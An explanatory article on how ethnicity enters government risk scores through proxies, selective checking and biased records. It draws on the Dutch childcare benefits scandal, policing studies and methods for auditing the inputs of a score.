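# Ethnicity in government risk scores: proxies, indirect effects and the limits of causal reasoning

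## What government risk scores are and why ethnicity is at issue

A risk score is a number or ranking that estimates how likely a person is to break a rule, and officials use it to choose whom to check. Governments use such scores because they have too many files to check by hand. About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, for example. The score lets caseworkers start with the files where they expect to find the most violations. It can do this without anyone recording a person's ethnicity. Yet Dutch parents with a migration background (a register category based on a person's and the parents' countries of birth) were checked far more often than other parents, and finding out how that happens takes some work.

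### How an agency makes a score

An agency builds a risk score from old cases. For each case it has a label, which is the recorded outcome that the score should predict, such as whether an application turned out to be wrong. It also has input variables, which are facts about the case such as income, household, address or the distance between home and day care. A computer program finds which combinations of inputs went with a bad outcome and produces a model, a formula that turns the inputs of a new case into a number. If x stands for a person's inputs and y for the label (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the score s(x) estimates the probability that y = 1 given x. The agency ranks new cases by s(x), sets a threshold and passes the cases above it to an official, who checks the data, phones or asks for documents. The threshold often depends more on how many staff are available than on a judgment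 about how much suspicion is enough.

Some agencies write the selection rules themselves instead of training a model. *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling* (Haitsma, 2025) studied how two Dutch social security agencies deal with the risk of discrimination, and concluded that safeguards should cover these simpler systems as well as trained models.

The labels used to train risk models are open to doubt. A model trained on recorded violations predicts recorded violations, which leave out any that officials didn't look for. Labels also tend to group mistakes with fraud, because unlawful receipt means getting a benefit without being entitled to it, whether by mistake or on purpose. The outcomes of one year's checks often become the next year's labels.

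### Where governments use them

Government risk scoring is best documented in welfare benefits. In Denmark, the human rights organisation Amnesty International found that the welfare authority uses a model called Model Abroad, which flags recipients with "medium and high-strength ties" to countries outside the European Economic Area for fraud investigation. Another Danish model, Really Single, is meant to detect people who hide a partner, and its design puts multi-generational households, which are common among migrants, at risk of being flagged. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with a machine-learning model that journalists at Lighthouse Reports later obtained and tested.

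The US Internal Revenue Service scores individual tax returns for the likelihood that an audit would change the amount due. The Dutch student finance agency DUO selected students for checks on the grant for those living away from home. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, describes a Home Office tool that prioritises immigration cases and a system that uses a red or green light to flag possible sham marriages. Probation services estimate the chance that a convicted person will reoffend, and the Dutch service has used OxRec, a formula from the University of Oxford. In policing, it is less clear what counts as a risk score. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026) cites a 2025 observation by the Dutch police's scientific advisory council that data and thinking in terms of risk increasingly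 steer police work. The Staatscommissie, a state commission that advises the Dutch government on discrimination and racism, was set up partly because of the affair described next.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study get back part of what they pay for day care, from 33.3 per cent at high incomes to 96 per cent at low ones. The benefits department of the tax authority pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so the poorer the family, the larger the sum it may have to return. The government took a harder line on fraud from 2011, and tightened it further after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the department introduced a risk classification model.

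The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the risk-scoring system for childcare benefit applications in its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (the processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants). Staff had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. Training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, each with its own points. Every month the system used it to give each application a score between 0 and 1. One employee told the regulator that the hundred highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers. The department wrote that caseworkers in principle saw every application above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that. Payment could be delayed until the caseworker had finished, and the caseworker could not see which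 indicators had produced the high score.

One indicator was whether someone was a Dutch citizen. The department had a sound reason to receive nationality data from the population register, because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence. The model used a much cruder version, which counted Dutch citizens with a second passport as Dutch and grouped all other nationalities together. Not being a Dutch citizen raised the score, and on the May 2018 scorecard the two values differed by nine points. The department's director stressed that citizenship alone could not produce a high score, since that took a combination of indicators. Documents show that the indicator was in use from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority itself dated it back to 2013. It was dropped because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict anything.

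The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, on fairly narrow grounds. The department had to justify the distinction it made and could not. EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and people from outside the EU with a valid residence permit can claim the benefit, but the indicator put them in the same category as people with no right to it. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or permit would have separated these groups better and been less intrusive.

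Caseworkers and fraud teams also used nationality outside the model. After a suspicion about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff pulled data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The department's own scan then found no link between nationality and abuse. News reports at the time, such as the one by the Associated Press (2020), focused on double nationality. The department stored this information and fraud teams requested it, but the model never used it as an indicator. The AP report quotes the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying, "The whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner." In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. Almost two years later, the department's director conceded that this had been wrong or incomplete.

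Serious readers of the same facts disagree about whether any of this was *ethnic* discrimination. The regulator could not establish that the department aimed to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or that its use of nationality foreseeably had that result, so it held racial discrimination unproven. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) instead calls the model racial profiling. It argues that European courts count common nationality among the marks of an ethnic group, so a score that penalises foreign nationality treats people differently by ethnicity. The dispute is about how closely an input must track ethnicity before using it amounts to using ethnicity, and the same question arises for almost every input a government might choose.

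The tax authority could reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit and stop future payments over a missing signature on a day-care contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. These claims easily ran to tens of thousands of euros. Officials automatically marked anyone labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 as guilty of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. The department also had to recover enough to cover the cost of its new methods, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming money. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty describes debt, lost jobs, evictions and divorces, but does not blame all of this on the model, which was one part of a harsh system.

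The cabinet resigned in January 2021. That November the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The national statistics office counted 2,090 children of affected parents whom authorities had placed in care between 2015 and June 2022, according to *Far more children taken from homes of victims in tax office benefits scandal* (NL Times, 2022). The count does not show how many of them would have stayed at home without the scandal. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, with an average award of about €40,400.

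The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face supervisory action, according to *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (NL Times, 2022). In the papers of the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, a member cites the statistics office's figure that 70 per cent of victims had a migration background. Another question in the Tweede Kamer gave the rate among Turkish Dutch people as eight times that of people without a migration background, and the rate among Moroccan Dutch people as six times. The minister answered that nobody had analysed why. The benefits department held no data on ethnicity, so it could not repeat the Institute's calculation. In a further reply to the Tweede Kamer, the government doubted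 whether the Institute had taken enough account of who claims the benefit.

The citizenship indicator cannot be the whole explanation, because it gave no extra points to victims who held a Dutch passport, with or without a second one. If their background raised their chance of a check, it did so in some other way. Caseworkers may have played a part, since they could see a second nationality on their screens, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer. So may the scorecard's other indicators, of which there were dozens.

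### Pathways from ethnicity to a score

A diagram helps keep such routes apart. For example, a hypothetical welfare office might score recipients on the risk that they are receiving benefits unlawfully. The score leaves out ethnicity but uses income from abroad (such as a small foreign pension or rent from a house in another country) and whether the person has a police record.

```
ethnicity → foreign income → score
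ethnicity → police record  → score
```

This is a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that point from causes to effects, with no loops. An arrow from ethnicity to foreign income represents the claim that people with family abroad more often have money there because of that background. An arrow from foreign income to the score means that the formula uses foreign income, which anyone with access to the model can verify. A pathway is a chain of arrows from ethnicity to the score. It is direct if it has one arrow and indirect if it passes through other variables, which are called mediators. In this office both pathways are indirect, with foreign income and the police record as mediators. There would also be a direct pathway if the office put ethnicity itself into the formula.

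Both inputs are also proxies, meaning inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic not itself used. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as ethnicity, on which the law forbids or restricts different treatment. Proxies are easy to confuse with mediators. Foreign income is a proxy if it is correlated with ethnicity, whereas calling it a mediator means that ethnicity affects it and that it in turn affects the score. A mediator need not be recorded in the files. For example, if employers turn away applicants with foreign names, and this lowers the applicants' income, that treatment is a mediator between ethnicity and income even though no agency records it.

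Direct discrimination is different treatment on a protected ground, such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Causal pathways are also called direct or indirect, but these labels do not settle the legal question, because an indirect pathway may or may not have a good justification.

### Why a higher score is hard to interpret

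Suppose the office finds that one ethnic group scores higher on average. Members of the group may break the rule more often, perhaps because reporting income from abroad is harder than reporting a Dutch salary. Or their circumstances may lead them to make more claims and give them more chances to make a mistake. *Integratie en samenleven 2024* (2024), from the national statistics office CBS, reports that people with origins outside the Netherlands have lower incomes on average, less often have work and more often depend on benefits. Lower incomes meant more exposure under the childcare rules, because low earners received the largest advances and faced the largest repayment claims.

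The difference may also come from selective checking, in which officials check some groups more than others and so record more of their violations. Take two groups of 10,000 people. Officials check 500 people in the first group and find 50 violations, then check 1,000 in the second and find 100. The second group has twice as many recorded violations, although one check in ten found a violation in both groups. The recorded totals would be the same if officials had checked 500 people in each group and the second group had broken the rule twice as often. A model trained only on recorded violations cannot distinguish these two cases. One of the Staatscommissie's main objections to profiling is that the historical data already reflect earlier selective checks.

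Finally, the records can be wrong. In April 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority again, over a list of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority had often got personal details wrong, so people were listed as fraudsters by mistake, according to WTOP (2022), *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*. An internal investigation found that staff had instructions to use nationality and appearance as signs of risk. If these errors fall more heavily on one group, a model trained on the list will reproduce them in its risk scores.

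These explanations can all hold at once, in proportions that cannot be read from the score. An assessment of a score should begin with how the records were created, because every later step depends on them. The next step is to identify which inputs act as proxies and measure the gap between groups. The assessors can then draw the causal graph with people who know the casework and decide which pathways are legitimate, which is a matter of law and politics as much as statistics. Only then is it worth estimating how much of ethnicity's effect follows each pathway and considering what those estimates cannot establish. Finally, someone has to decide whether to repair the score, replace it or stop using it, as the Staatscommissie wants the government to do with all its data-driven profiling.

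## How ethnicity affects what governments record

Ethnicity can affect what a file contains by changing a person's circumstances, for instance through discrimination in work or housing, or by changing what officials look for and write down. In *Fair algorithms in context*, a CBS working paper, Helwegen and Braaksma (2020) separate these two effects by following data through several levels. The levels are reality, the part of it that somebody could measure (observable), the part that somebody did measure (observed) and the part that developers select to train a model (used).

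A welfare recipient's actual income includes every euro they get. Cash from an uncle is hard for the welfare office to observe. The office observes wages because employers report them. It could also observe rent from a house in Morocco, but it learns of this only if the recipient declares it or an investigator looks for it. Developers might then train the model on only the past five years of investigations.

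Each step can add or widen an ethnic difference, including the last, which looks purely technical. The Dutch probation service applied the OxRec formula about 44,000 times a year. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the formula was based on data from a different population. The justice inspectorate also found software errors and badly outdated figures. The service stopped using the formula after the inspectorate reported in February 2026.

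Helwegen and Braaksma use policing to illustrate the effect of recording. If a department sends its few officers where it expects crime, its records will exaggerate the share of crime committed by any ethnic group that is overrepresented there. Real differences in offending may exist as well, so critics of a score and the officials who defend it can both have good evidence. Few people object to correcting a model for a lopsided sample, which makes its predictions more accurate. Adjusting it to remove a real difference makes its predictions less accurate, and whether to do so anyway is a political or ethical choice.

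### Income, household and address

Income is the clearest case of a real difference, since people with origins outside the Netherlands earn less on average. Discrimination probably causes some of that difference. The Staatscommissie cites research by the SCP, the government's social research institute, linking repeated discrimination to economic vulnerability. This is a correlation, and causation may run in both directions, because people with little money deal more often with landlords, temp agencies and benefit offices, any of which may discriminate.

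Income can also affect who is selected even when the selection rule doesn't include it. At the time of the childcare scandal, the tax authority considered people with the highest benefits the most likely to commit fraud. This principle was called *hothor*, from the Dutch for "high benefit, high risk". Because low earners received the most, the rule picked out the poorest families.

People who have lived or worked abroad more often have foreign income, and they may also depend more on benefits. The Dutch state pension builds up with years of residence, so someone who arrived at forty usually gets less than the full amount and has more reason to claim a supplement that depends on other income and assets. How much foreign income is recorded also depends on whom the authority asks. A Danish welfare authority that flags people with ties outside Europe will find more undeclared foreign money among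 them than among people it never asks. A retired couple with no migration background who rent out a cottage in France may have the same kind of income but a blank field in their file, which the score would count as zero.

Household type depends on both how people live and how an official interprets it. Grandparents, parents and adult children share a home more often in some communities than in others, partly by preference and partly because they cannot afford or cannot get a second home. Someone whose spouse is abroad waiting for a visa may be both married and living alone. Standard categories handle such cases badly. The field may also record an investigator's conclusion instead of what the person declared, for example if the investigator decided after a home visit that a lodger was really a partner. Each investigation that follows a flag from a model such as Denmark's Really Single gives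 an official another chance to change the field.

Recorded education depends on where a person went to school. A Dutch diploma can reach the file from an official register, while a foreign one may need a formal valuation first. An engineer who never applied for one can appear in the records with no qualification. Schools can also stream children differently by background, which would make the recorded level a product of earlier treatment. Language scores, where an office keeps them, carry similar information. Helwegen and Braaksma use ability in Dutch as their example of a variable that can bring migration background into a model that leaves it out. (Testing for this is the subject of the next section.)

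Debt is an especially suspect predictor because the creditor may be the state. For example, a municipality might use problem debts to predict welfare fraud and score a family that still owes money from the childcare scandal. The debt reflects how often the tax authority checked the family and how harshly it reacted, but the municipality's model would use it as a measure of the family's reliability.

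A person's postcode reflects rents, waiting lists for social housing, family networks and any discrimination by landlords. It also determines which inspectors and patrols they meet. The Staatscommissie names postcode, along with double nationality, as data that can lead to indirect discrimination. It also cites an investigation by the accountants KPMG into a risk analysis model that the tax authority, the benefits department and customs used. The model processed second nationalities, and staff regularly searched it by postcode and surname. Because staff searched by postcode, some neighbourhoods received attention that others did not, and whatever staff found there could enter the records.

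### The fraud label

The label has more influence than any single input, because the model learns from it which values of the other fields matter. In the Netherlands, the meaning of the fraud label changed in 2013. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had wanted the government to use the word "fraud" only for deception that could be assumed to be intentional. The cabinet chose a broader "social" concept that included a culpable failure to provide information. As a result, people who had made a mistake on a form could be recorded as fraudsters and face repayment claims and high fines.

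Ethnicity can also affect the records through this broad label. Suppose two groups contain equal numbers of deliberate cheats, but one has more people who read Dutch poorly, have income from two countries or deal with three agencies at once. That group will make more mistakes, and under the 2013 definition it will have more fraud. The records are accurate under that definition, but a model trained on them will still send fraud investigators to people who mainly needed help with the form.

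A person can get the label only after somebody has checked them. Students with a migration background were more likely than others to have their grant for living away from home checked, and parents of foreign descent were more likely to have their childcare benefit checked. The groups therefore had unequal chances of getting a label before anyone trained or retrained a model on the results.

### Selective checking from one year to the next

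The effect can last for years even if the groups do not really differ. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 recipients, and 5 per cent of each group receive a benefit unlawfully. The office checks a random 10 per cent of one group and a random 20 per cent of the other, and finds every violation among the people it checks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unlawful receipt in reality | 500 | 500 |
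| Checks | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases found | 50 | 100 |
| Cases per 100 recipients | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cases per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |

Next year the office again has staff for 3,000 checks and divides them in proportion to the recorded cases, so group A gets 1,000 and group B gets 2,000. It again finds 50 cases in group A and 100 in group B, and this false gap will recur every year even if nobody in the office is prejudiced. Collecting more data doesn't help. After ten years the office has recorded 500 cases from group A and 1,000 from group B, which makes the false gap look much better supported.

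The last two rows of the table show how the developers' choice of training data affects the model. If they count everyone without a recorded violation as honest, the model learns that group B is twice as risky, but if they train it only on people whom the office checked, it learns that the groups are equally risky. The second method works here because the office chose whom to check at random within each group. It can fail if caseworkers checked members of group A only on strong suspicion and members of group B on a hunch, which is one reason why random checks are useful for comparison.

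A ranking can distort the records more than a proportional split of checks. If the score depended only on group and the office checked the highest scores first, all 3,000 checks next year would go to group B. The office would find 150 cases there and none in group A.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process mathematically for police patrols. In their model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds a red ball for each past crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls therefore represents the department's belief about where crime happens, and it sets the chance that the officer visits area A next.

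If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls should settle at 50 per cent. Instead, in the long run it settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The welfare office's records give a starting point of 50 red balls and 100 black ones, so the distribution is centred on one third. The share ends up between 26 and 41 per cent in about 19 runs out of 20, and is very unlikely to reach 50 per cent.

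If the crime rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. With a rate of 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, all patrols eventually go to area B. A patrol is more likely to record a crime in B than in A, each crime recorded there makes another visit to B more likely, and nothing in the model corrects the imbalance.

The model leaves out crime that residents report, which police hear about wherever officers are patrolling. When Ensign and colleagues added these reports, the distortion shrank but did not disappear. By a rough calculation from their formula, giving equal weight to reported and discovered crime would send 53.6 per cent of patrols to the 11 per cent area, which has 52.4 per cent of the crime. That error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the paper cites evidence that they don't. Benefit violations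 are closer to the model without reports because, although there may be tip-offs, an overpayment has no victim to report it.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. They built on work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had combined police records with public health data on drug use and shown that the commercial program PredPol would keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of where drug use took place. Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which had 609 and 379. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, but the urn model sent all of them there when it used only discovered crime. PredPol's results varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right share. These simulations show what such a system would do under stated assumptions, and do not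 measure what any police force did.

The paper's remedy is to give each discovery less weight the more often police visit the area. In the welfare example, the office can divide the number of cases it found in each group by the rate at which it checked that group. That gives 50 / 0.10 = 500 for group A and 100 / 0.20 = 500 for group B, which are the true numbers. To do this, the office must know its checking rates and have checked some people in every group. In the Oakland simulations, a version of this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right shares, although PredPol remained noisy.

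Reweighting corrects only the records. Helwegen and Braaksma describe a different kind of feedback loop, in which a bank refuses loans to people with low credit scores, the refusal worsens their finances, and the next model gives them a lower score that is now accurate. Repayment claims in the childcare scandal had the same effect on families that lost homes or jobs. By then, selective checking had produced a real difference in these families' circumstances, and correcting the checking rates would not remove it from the data.

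### Prior offences and who enters police records

Police data raise a harder problem, because nobody knows how many people the police could have recorded. A welfare office has a list of all its recipients, including the ones it never checked, whereas a police database contains only the people whom officers stopped or arrested.

Some Dutch evidence suggests that ethnicity strongly affects who gets recorded. According to Controle Alt Delete's *Dossier* on racial profiling, young white people and young people of colour report similar amounts of offending, yet young people of colour are five times as likely to become a suspect and ten times as likely to get a prison sentence for the same offence. The group campaigns against ethnic profiling, and its comparison assumes that people of all backgrounds are equally frank about their offences. In a survey of nearly 2,000 people in Amsterdam that the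 group helped run, men with a non-western migration background were twice as likely as white Dutch men to be stopped. There is no better national figure because the Dutch police do not systematically register stops. The scientific advisory council of the Dutch police adds that some groups, often vulnerable ones, leave more digital traces and may therefore attract disproportionate attention.

A field for prior offences reflects both what a person did and how closely the police were watching. Some people are missing from the records for reasons connected with ethnicity, which can even reverse the apparent direction of discrimination.

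Suppose police encounter 200 people from the majority and 200 from a minority, where an encounter means that an officer sees someone, whether or not the officer stops them. In each group, half of the encounters are serious, such as an assault in progress, and half are minor. Officers stop everyone in the serious encounters, but in the minor ones they stop only people from the minority. They use force in 40 per cent of serious stops and 10 per cent of minor stops, regardless of the person's group.

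| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 200 | 200 |
| Serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Minor stops | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 40 | 50 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 25% |
| Force per encounter | 20% | 25% |

The police stop members of the minority in situations where they let others pass, so a member of the minority is more likely to experience force. Most of these additional stops involve no force, however, so they lower the share of the minority's recorded stops in which police use force. An analyst who has only the records will therefore wrongly conclude that police are rougher with the majority.

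Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, proved a general version of this. Their causal graph has these arrows:

```
race → stop → force
race → force
officer's suspicion → stop
officer's suspicion → force
```

Police records contain only encounters that led to a stop, and race affects who is stopped. Among people who were stopped, race and suspicion become related even if they were unrelated among everyone the police encountered, because someone from the majority had to look more suspicious to be stopped than someone from the minority. Comparing the two groups within the records therefore compares people in different situations. Adding control variables doesn't generally solve this, because the database doesn't include the officer's sense of threat.

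Under a few assumptions, the effect of race on force among the minority members who were stopped equals the recorded gap plus a correction. The correction is the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a majority member, multiplied by the majority's recorded rate of force. In the example, that share is half, so the effect is −15 + 0.5 × 40 = 5 percentage points, which has the opposite sign to the recorded gap.

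Knox and colleagues applied this correction to about five million stops by the New York police between 2003 and 2013. They took the share of stops that were discriminatory from earlier studies, one of which implied 32 per cent for Black civilians and another at least 34 per cent. The usual analysis suggested that about 10 per cent of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened if they had been white. The corrected figure was 39 per cent. It depends directly on the estimated share of discriminatory stops, which nobody can observe, although it helps that two different methods gave similar estimates.

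They also assume that police never stop a white person where they would let a minority member pass, that officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances once the analysis has adjusted for the recorded details, and that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen to anyone as in discretionary ones. The last assumption may fail if the officers who make the most discretionary stops are also the most violent. If force followed 60 per cent of minor stops in the example, the records would show force in 40 per cent of stops of the majority and 50 per cent of stops of the minority. An analyst who wanted to know whether officers treat people differently *after* stopping them would then find a ten-point gap where there is none.

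The method also leaves out decisions that police make before any encounter, such as where to patrol. If they send twice as many officers to one neighbourhood, its residents will have more encounters, and a study that starts from encounters will not count this as discrimination.

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, replied with a measure that requires less information: the ratio of the minority's risk of force per encounter to the majority's. This equals the ratio in the records times a "bias factor", which is the ratio of minority to majority members among stops divided by the same ratio among encounters. In the example, the recorded ratio is 25 / 40 = 0.625. There are two minority members for each majority member among stops and equal numbers among encounters, so the bias factor is 2. The corrected ratio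 is therefore 1.25, which matches the risks per encounter of 25 per cent for the minority and 20 per cent for the majority.

For New York, the recorded ratio for Black compared with white civilians was 1.29. It rose to 13.6 when corrected with census-type data on who lives in the area, and to between 16.7 and 32.3 when corrected with various groups from a national survey on police contact. The corrected figures are too uncertain to use as measurements, because neither source counts encounters and residents are a poor guide to who is on the street. The precinct that covers Central Park, for example, had 25 residents in the data. Zhao and colleagues call their external data crude approximations and note that leaving out visible behaviour may have inflated the effect, though they find it highly implausible that this explains all of it. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures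 in this way, because police often stop people who live elsewhere. The exercise does show that the answer can change by a factor of ten or more depending on what one assumes about people who never entered the records.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, object that selected records can still answer a narrower question. They consider a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it came before the prosecutor learned the suspect's race. If the researcher has all the information the prosecutor used, a condition Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, comparing similar cases can show whether race influenced the decision to charge. This condition would fail if, for instance, prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher lacks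 and these were more common in cases with white suspects. Applied to the 400 encounters, their approach would compare serious stops in the two groups and find that officers used force in 40 per cent of them in both, so officers did not discriminate in using force in those cases. The approach could not test for discrimination in minor stops, because the records contain none for the majority.

*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) replies that this condition would hold only by an unlikely coincidence, and that analyses relying on it can severely understate discrimination. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of decision in mind. When a prosecutor or welfare caseworker decides from a file, most of the information behind the decision is on record, and Gaebler and colleagues have a good case, but an officer on the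 street reacts to things nobody writes down. For a risk score, it is also not enough to ask whether the last decision was fair, because a model trained on stops or arrests absorbs the effects of every earlier decision. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) still counts selection among the major problems in the field, and also studies whether police treat groups differently depending on who lives in the neighbourhood.

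Knox and colleagues propose collecting the missing information. Speed cameras photograph every passing car, so researchers could link a sample of licence plates to police records to see whom officers stopped and whom they let go. Welfare agencies already have the equivalent, a full list of recipients, but they can calculate a checking rate only if they also keep records of checks that found nothing. Even the full list does not represent the whole population, because it omits people who were entitled to the benefit but never claimed it.

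### What to ask about each field

An auditor should find out who supplied each value, who could have had a value recorded, and what an empty field means. The useful questions differ by variable.

| Field | Questions about its origin |
|---|---|
| Income | Does it come from employers or from the recipient's own estimate? Which jobs lead to the most corrections afterwards? |
| Foreign income | Whom did officials ask about money abroad, and what prompted them? Does a blank mean "none" or "nobody asked"? |
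| Household type | Did the recipient declare it, or did an investigator decide it? How does the form handle grandparents or a spouse abroad? |
| Education | How does a foreign diploma enter the file? Does "unknown" count as "low"? |
| Debt | Who is the creditor? Did the debt follow from an earlier check, and has a court or agency since cancelled it? |
| Address | Do inspectors or police already concentrate on this area? Have staff used the postcode as a search term? |
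| Prior offences | Does the field contain convictions, charges, suspicions or stops? Do cases that ended in acquittal stay in it? |
| Fraud label | Does it separate intent from mistakes? How was the person selected for the check? Do successful appeals change the label? |

Auditors should ask for work instructions, search logs and old versions of the data as well as explanations from staff, because those explanations can be as unreliable as the tax authority's assurance to the regulator about nationality.

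## Finding proxies for ethnicity among a score's inputs

An office that deletes the ethnicity field still has all the other fields affected by ethnicity. Suppose a welfare office has 20,000 recipients, 10,000 from each of two ethnic groups, and its files flag people with income from abroad. The flag applies to 1,000 people in the first group and 6,000 in the second.

| | First group | Second group | Share from second group |
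|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1,000 | 6,000 | 86% |
| No flag | 9,000 | 4,000 | 31% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

Without any other information, a recipient has a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the second group. The flag raises that chance to 86 per cent (6,000 / 7,000), and its absence lowers it to 31 per cent (4,000 / 13,000). Someone who guessed "second group" for everyone with the flag and "first group" for everyone else would be correct for 15,000 of the 20,000 people.

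A risk model doesn't guess people's ethnicity, and it doesn't need to for the two groups' scores to differ. If people with the flag have more recorded violations, the model adds points for the flag, and those points go to 60 per cent of the second group and 10 per cent of the first.

### Testing the inputs

The simplest test measures how strongly each input is associated with ethnicity. The correlation between the flag and the group is 0.52. Another common measure, mutual information, is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it is 0.21, on a scale from 0 (the flag gives no information about the group) to 1 (the flag fully determines the group).

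An average measure of association, such as mutual information, can hide a near-perfect link for some people. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, calculated the mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the householder in US census data from 1994. It was only 0.271, yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were men. The average was modest because categories such as "not in family" reveal little about sex. An auditor should also look at the full table of counts, though small cells can mislead. In the same data, everyone whose native country was Laos belonged to one racial category, but there were only 23 of them.

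Testing inputs one at a time also misses combinations. A recipient who has spent 25 years on the Dutch population register could be a 25-year-old born in the Netherlands or a 50-year-old who arrived at 25. Neither age nor time on the register alone shows who has lived abroad, but an office with both can tell.

To find combinations of inputs that together act as a proxy for ethnicity, the auditor trains a second model to predict ethnicity from all the inputs and tests it on people whose data was not used in training. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the score itself, so that the audit can find any pattern the score could use. The auditor should compare the second model's accuracy with a baseline, because if 90 per cent of recipients belong to one group, a model that always predicts that group is right 90 per cent of the time without using any of the inputs. A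 reassuring overall figure can also hide a small group that the model identifies very reliably, so the auditor should look at each group separately. But searching through many groups and combinations will turn up some patterns by chance.

Both tests require the ethnicity of at least a sample of recipients, which the Dutch benefits department didn't have. Both also measure only what the inputs could reveal about ethnicity. Weerts and colleagues call this proxy capacity, and distinguish it from proxy use, where the score depends on the proxy. A model may not use an input that reveals ethnicity, either because the input doesn't help to predict the label or because another input predicts it better.

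To test whether a score relies on an input, an auditor changes that input, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the score. Suppose the flag adds 0.15 to a person's score. Switching it off for everybody lowers the average score by 0.09 in the second group and by 0.015 in the first, so the flag accounts for 0.075 of the gap between them. The auditor can read the flag's effect from its points in a simple scorecard, but in a more complex model the effect may differ from person to person, so the auditor has to rescore everyone.

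Changing one input at a time to see how the score moves can miss a proxy that is spread over several inputs. If address, household type and foreign income all carry much the same information, changing any one of them may hardly move the score, although changing all three would. The test can also produce combinations of inputs that no real person could have, such as a parent with no children. Even if changing foreign income has a large effect, this shows only that the score relies on it, not whether foreign income is predictive in itself or because it stands in for ethnicity.

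### What makes an input a proxy

Tschantz (2022) compared definitions of a proxy in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and found that they differ considerably. On a statistical definition, any input associated with ethnicity is a proxy. So many inputs qualify, and there are so many ways to measure association, that Tschantz warns of auditors going "proxy fishing". On a causal definition, which the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus and colleagues use, ethnicity must be a cause of the input. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use a stricter definition, under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because it stands in for the protected characteristic.

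The foreign-income flag can meet the statistical and causal definitions of a proxy without meeting the one based on use. The same office's records could have arisen in two ways. In one, foreign income is hard to report correctly, so people who have it make more mistakes, whatever their group. In the other, foreign income doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, but officials have checked the second group four times as often and recorded four times as many violations there.

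| Recorded violations | Foreign income causes mistakes | Officials check the second group more |
|---|---|---|
| First group, flag (1,000 people) | 71 | 20 |
| First group, no flag (9,000) | 346 | 180 |
| Second group, flag (6,000) | 429 | 480 |
| Second group, no flag (4,000) | 154 | 320 |
| Everyone with the flag (7,000) | 500 | 500 |
| Everyone without it (13,000) | 500 | 500 |

In both histories, the flag is associated with ethnicity, which is one of its causes. The flag also looks equally useful in both, since 7.1 per cent of people with it have a recorded violation, compared with 3.8 per cent of people without it. But in the first history, the rate within each ethnic group is nearly twice as high for people with the flag as for people without it. In the second, the rate is 2 per cent in one group and 8 per cent in the other, whether or not people have the flag. The flag predicts violations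 in the second history only because people who have it are more likely to belong to the heavily checked group.

An office without ethnicity data sees only the last two rows, which are identical, so it cannot tell which history produced its data. In the second history, a model with the ethnicity field would give the flag no weight, but deleting the field would make the model use the flag instead. Tschantz calls this substituting.

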